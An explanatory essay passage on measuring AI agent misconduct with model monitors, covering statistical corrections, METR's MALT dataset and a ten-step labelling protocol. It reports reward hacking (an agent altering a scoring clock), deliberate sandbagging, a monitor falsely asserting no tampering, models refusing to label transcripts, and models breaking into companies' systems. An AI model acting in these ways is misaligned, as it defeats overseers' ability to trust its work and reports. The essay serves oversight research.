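The method makes no assumption about how good the model is, but it requires the labelled and unlabelled records to come from the same population, so researchers need to label a random sample rather than a batch of last year's transcripts. The model's scores also have to be independent of the labelled sample. If researchers reword the prompt until the model agrees with those 200 human scores, the model and human scores will differ less in the sample than elsewhere, and the correction will be too small. They need one labelled set for improving the prompt and another for the correction.

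A refinement multiplies the model's scores by a weight in both parts of the formula. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that the estimate is unbiased for any fixed weight and, with a suitable weight, at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone. A weight of zero leaves only the human labels, which is the right choice if the model's scores are worthless.

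The gain is smaller for rare misconduct. Suppose people label a random 1,000 of 10,000 transcripts, the true rate is 5%, and the analyst has a sensitivity of 0.6 and a specificity of 0.99. The human labels alone give a margin of error of about ±1.4 percentage points, and prediction-powered inference reduces it to ±1.1. The Rogan–Gladen estimate has a margin of ±1.7, which is worse than using the human labels alone, because it uses the labels only to measure the analyst's errors and ignores how many cases people found in the sample. Rogan–Gladen is more useful when the labels come from elsewhere, such as planted cases, but then there is less reason to think the error rates apply to the records under study.

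### How well models catch misconduct in transcripts

METR (2025) built MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts), a dataset for measuring such error rates. It contains 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on 403 software and research tasks. People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 harmless runs and 1,676 with behaviour that could spoil an evaluation. The main behaviours of this kind are reward hacking (getting a good score by cheating) and sandbagging (doing badly on purpose).

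Only 171 of the 1,676 were natural. In the other 1,505, METR had told a model to misbehave. For sandbagging, METR always used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because it followed such instructions most consistently. The model often mentioned in its reasoning that the user had asked for sabotage, so METR had another Claude model edit those remarks out.

METR then had models from OpenAI and Anthropic rate each reviewed transcript from 0 to 10. It estimated that its staff could handle false alarms on about 5% of harmless runs. At that rate, the best monitors caught 87% of the reward hacking and 78% of the sandbagging. Telling a monitor which model it was reading about made no difference for sandbagging. Hiding the agent's reasoning made sandbagging harder to detect, since some sandbagging leaves no other trace.

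Some of the misses were glaring. One agent, asked to make a program faster, altered the clock that the scoring software used to time the program. The monitor, o4-mini, scored the transcript 0, and its output included the claim that the agent had not tampered with any timers.

METR warns that the planted cases are often obvious, so the catch rates may overstate how often a model that hides its intentions well would be caught. A search can also miss many cases. METR presumes that 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are harmless but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That is about 490 transcripts, nearly three times the number of natural cases it had found.

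A year later, Hall and Thompson repeated the test in *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026) with GPT-5, GPT-5 nano and three newer models, including GPT-6 Astra. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, the strongest model detected nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Detection has therefore improved for reward hacking but hardly changed for sandbagging, which fits METR's view that some sandbagging can't be detected from a transcript. Part of the improvement could be because newer models trained on the transcripts, 7,179 of which METR had put online.

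Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's wording so that the results would be comparable. Anyone planning to use a developer's newest model as the analyst should therefore test for refusals before designing the study.

Hall and Thompson conclude that models are not yet suitable where it is very important to catch nearly every case, but are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is. Such an estimate is useful only if somebody has precisely measured the monitor's false-alarm rate on records of the same kind. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve reward hacking. A monitor that catches 87% of them and raises false alarms on 5% of the rest will flag 582 runs, of which 495 involve no reward hacking. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which corrects for these error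 rates, gives the true figure of 1%. But if the false-alarm rate on these records is really 6% and the calculation still assumes 5%, the estimate rises to 2.2%.

Neither test settles whether a model is lenient towards related models, a question Hall and Thompson say they are beginning to work on. MALT's sandbagging cases are poorly suited to answering it because they all come from one Claude model. If different companies' monitors were compared on those cases, a difference in results could reflect either leniency towards a related model or a difference in ability. A better test would have each monitor read comparable misconduct by several companies' models.

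### What gets in the way of outsiders

These methods assume that somebody independent can read the transcripts. For conversations with customers, privacy usually prevents that. A developer can ask users for consent, but the sample is then no longer random, and users who agree may differ from those who don't. Trade secrets are another obstacle, because chains of thought and internal research logs can reveal how a company trains its models. There are also good scientific reasons to withhold records. For example, METR kept 3,740 MALT transcripts private so that models would not learn the answers to unpublished test tasks.

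Withdrawn models are hard to check because the best test of a suspected motive is to run the model again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a case in which Gemini 3 Pro had instructions to use only one particular tool. The tool was corrupted, and the model broke the rule in a way that looked like deliberate deception. When researchers clarified what it should do if the tool didn't work, the behaviour disappeared. This makes confusion a much better explanation, though it doesn't prove the original act was innocent. Nobody could have obtained this evidence from the transcript alone.

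Insiders can also miss incidents when there are many records to review. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test sessions and found that its models had broken into three companies' systems. It later discovered that it had overlooked a set of sessions containing a fourth incident, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*. An outsider who drew a random sample from the original 141,006 would have missed it too, so outsiders need to check that the list of sessions is complete before they check the labels.

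People may also be unable to follow what they are labelling. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 45 expert scientists to assess reviews of scientific papers, and long agent transcripts can demand as much expertise, plus patience with the agents' private vocabulary. Both correction methods treat human labels as the truth. If labellers miss one true case in five, the analysis will estimate a true rate of 5% as about 4%, and the interval around that estimate will not reflect the error. Having two people label each transcript helps, though both may miss the same subtle sabotage. Where possible, labellers should also have the tool outputs and the finished files.

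### What METR asks for and why developers refuse

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says independent investigators of a serious incident should be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the incident in its original environment, and interview staff. They should also be able to run classifiers over the training data, for instance to count how often similar behaviour occurred in training. For the most thorough investigations, METR would like developers to retrain models without parts of that data. It accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

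Developers have reasons to resist sharing transcripts and training data with outside investigators, restarting the model for them, or letting them question staff. Transcripts and training data reveal methods that competitors would like to copy. A company may not want to restart a model that has just broken into someone else's systems. Answering investigators' questions takes staff away from fixing the problem, and lawyers may worry about what employees say.

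Some of these reasons are stronger than others. Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' conversations but a weak reason to withhold records of security tests that involved no customers. Secrecy is a better reason to restrict what investigators publish than what they read, since they can work on the company's premises. A classifier that returns only counts would reveal little about the training data. The safety objection to restarting a model is serious, but it is a reason to use a properly sealed environment and to preserve the weights. Retraining a large model to test one explanation is so expensive that refusing would often be reasonable.

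Anthropic has recently moved much closer to METR's position. It engaged METR for an initial eight weeks to examine the break-ins by Anthropic's own models, with access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that Anthropic went further in October 2026, giving six METR employees company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. They can publish without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture.

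This removes much of the developer's control over what outsiders see and say, but readers still can't check the evidence for themselves. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, which shows that an outsider with access can disagree in public. METR also notes that the section relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, so readers without access have to decide whether to believe Anthropic or METR.

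METR can at least tell readers whether a company removed anything else important to the conclusions, as it did in the Hugging Face case. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* does this for four companies. The statement is easy to include, and if a company refuses to allow it, readers can draw their own conclusion from its absence.

### A protocol

A company or an outside group could take the following steps with a few hundred hours of human labelling. If it can't do one, it should report why.

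1. **Fix the question in advance.** Write down the categories, the treatment of borderline cases and the planned calculations, and store them with someone outside the team. State who chose them, who pays and who benefits from a high or a low figure.
2. **Count the runs.** List every run that started, from the system's own records, and report how many left a complete transcript. Inspect a random sample of the rest.
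3. **Describe the relationship.** Name the exact versions of the models that produced and analysed the records, and state whether they share weights, a developer or training data.
4. **Develop the prompt on separate labels.** Improve it on one labelled set, then stop changing it. Merge categories that the analyst can't tell apart, as METR did in its Hugging Face report when its classifier kept confusing attempts to trick the scorer with attempts to tamper with logs.
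5. **Run the analysis in a fresh context.** Present each transcript as a document, without the producer's name or the consequences of the result. Record refusals as a separate category. Have another developer's model label a random part.
6. **Plant known cases.** Include subtle ones, some by the analyst's own relatives and some by unrelated models, and report the catch rate for each group.
7. **Have people label a new random sample.** They should see neither the analyst's labels nor each other's. Take extra transcripts from the flagged group if cases are rare, and weight the results accordingly. Check factual claims against tool calls and files.
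8. **Correct the figure.** Use prediction-powered inference where the labels are a random sample of the same records. Calculate sensitivity and specificity separately for each model and period.
9. **Publish the counts behind the correction.** Include the prompt, the intervals, any redactions and who could have blocked publication. Let an outside group relabel some transcripts, on the company's premises if necessary.
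10. **Repeat the labelling** when either the analyst or the model under study changes.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* is a good model for the ninth step. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to decide whether items from different reviewers of the same paper were similar. They report that it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, and they assumed these rates held for all 65,704 pairs. To calculate intervals, they repeatedly resampled whole papers, because pairs from one paper resemble each other. A log study should do the same with tasks, since ten runs of one task contain less information than single runs of ten tasks.

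A result for 10,000 hypothetical transcripts, each from a different task, might then read: "The analyst flagged 4.0% of the transcripts. In a random sample of 1,000, two people working independently found 50 cases. The analyst had flagged 30 of these cases and 10 of the other 950 transcripts. The corrected rate is 5.0%, with a 95% interval of 3.9% to 6.1%. Another 300 runs left no complete transcript and are not included. The company that built both models chose the definition of a case."
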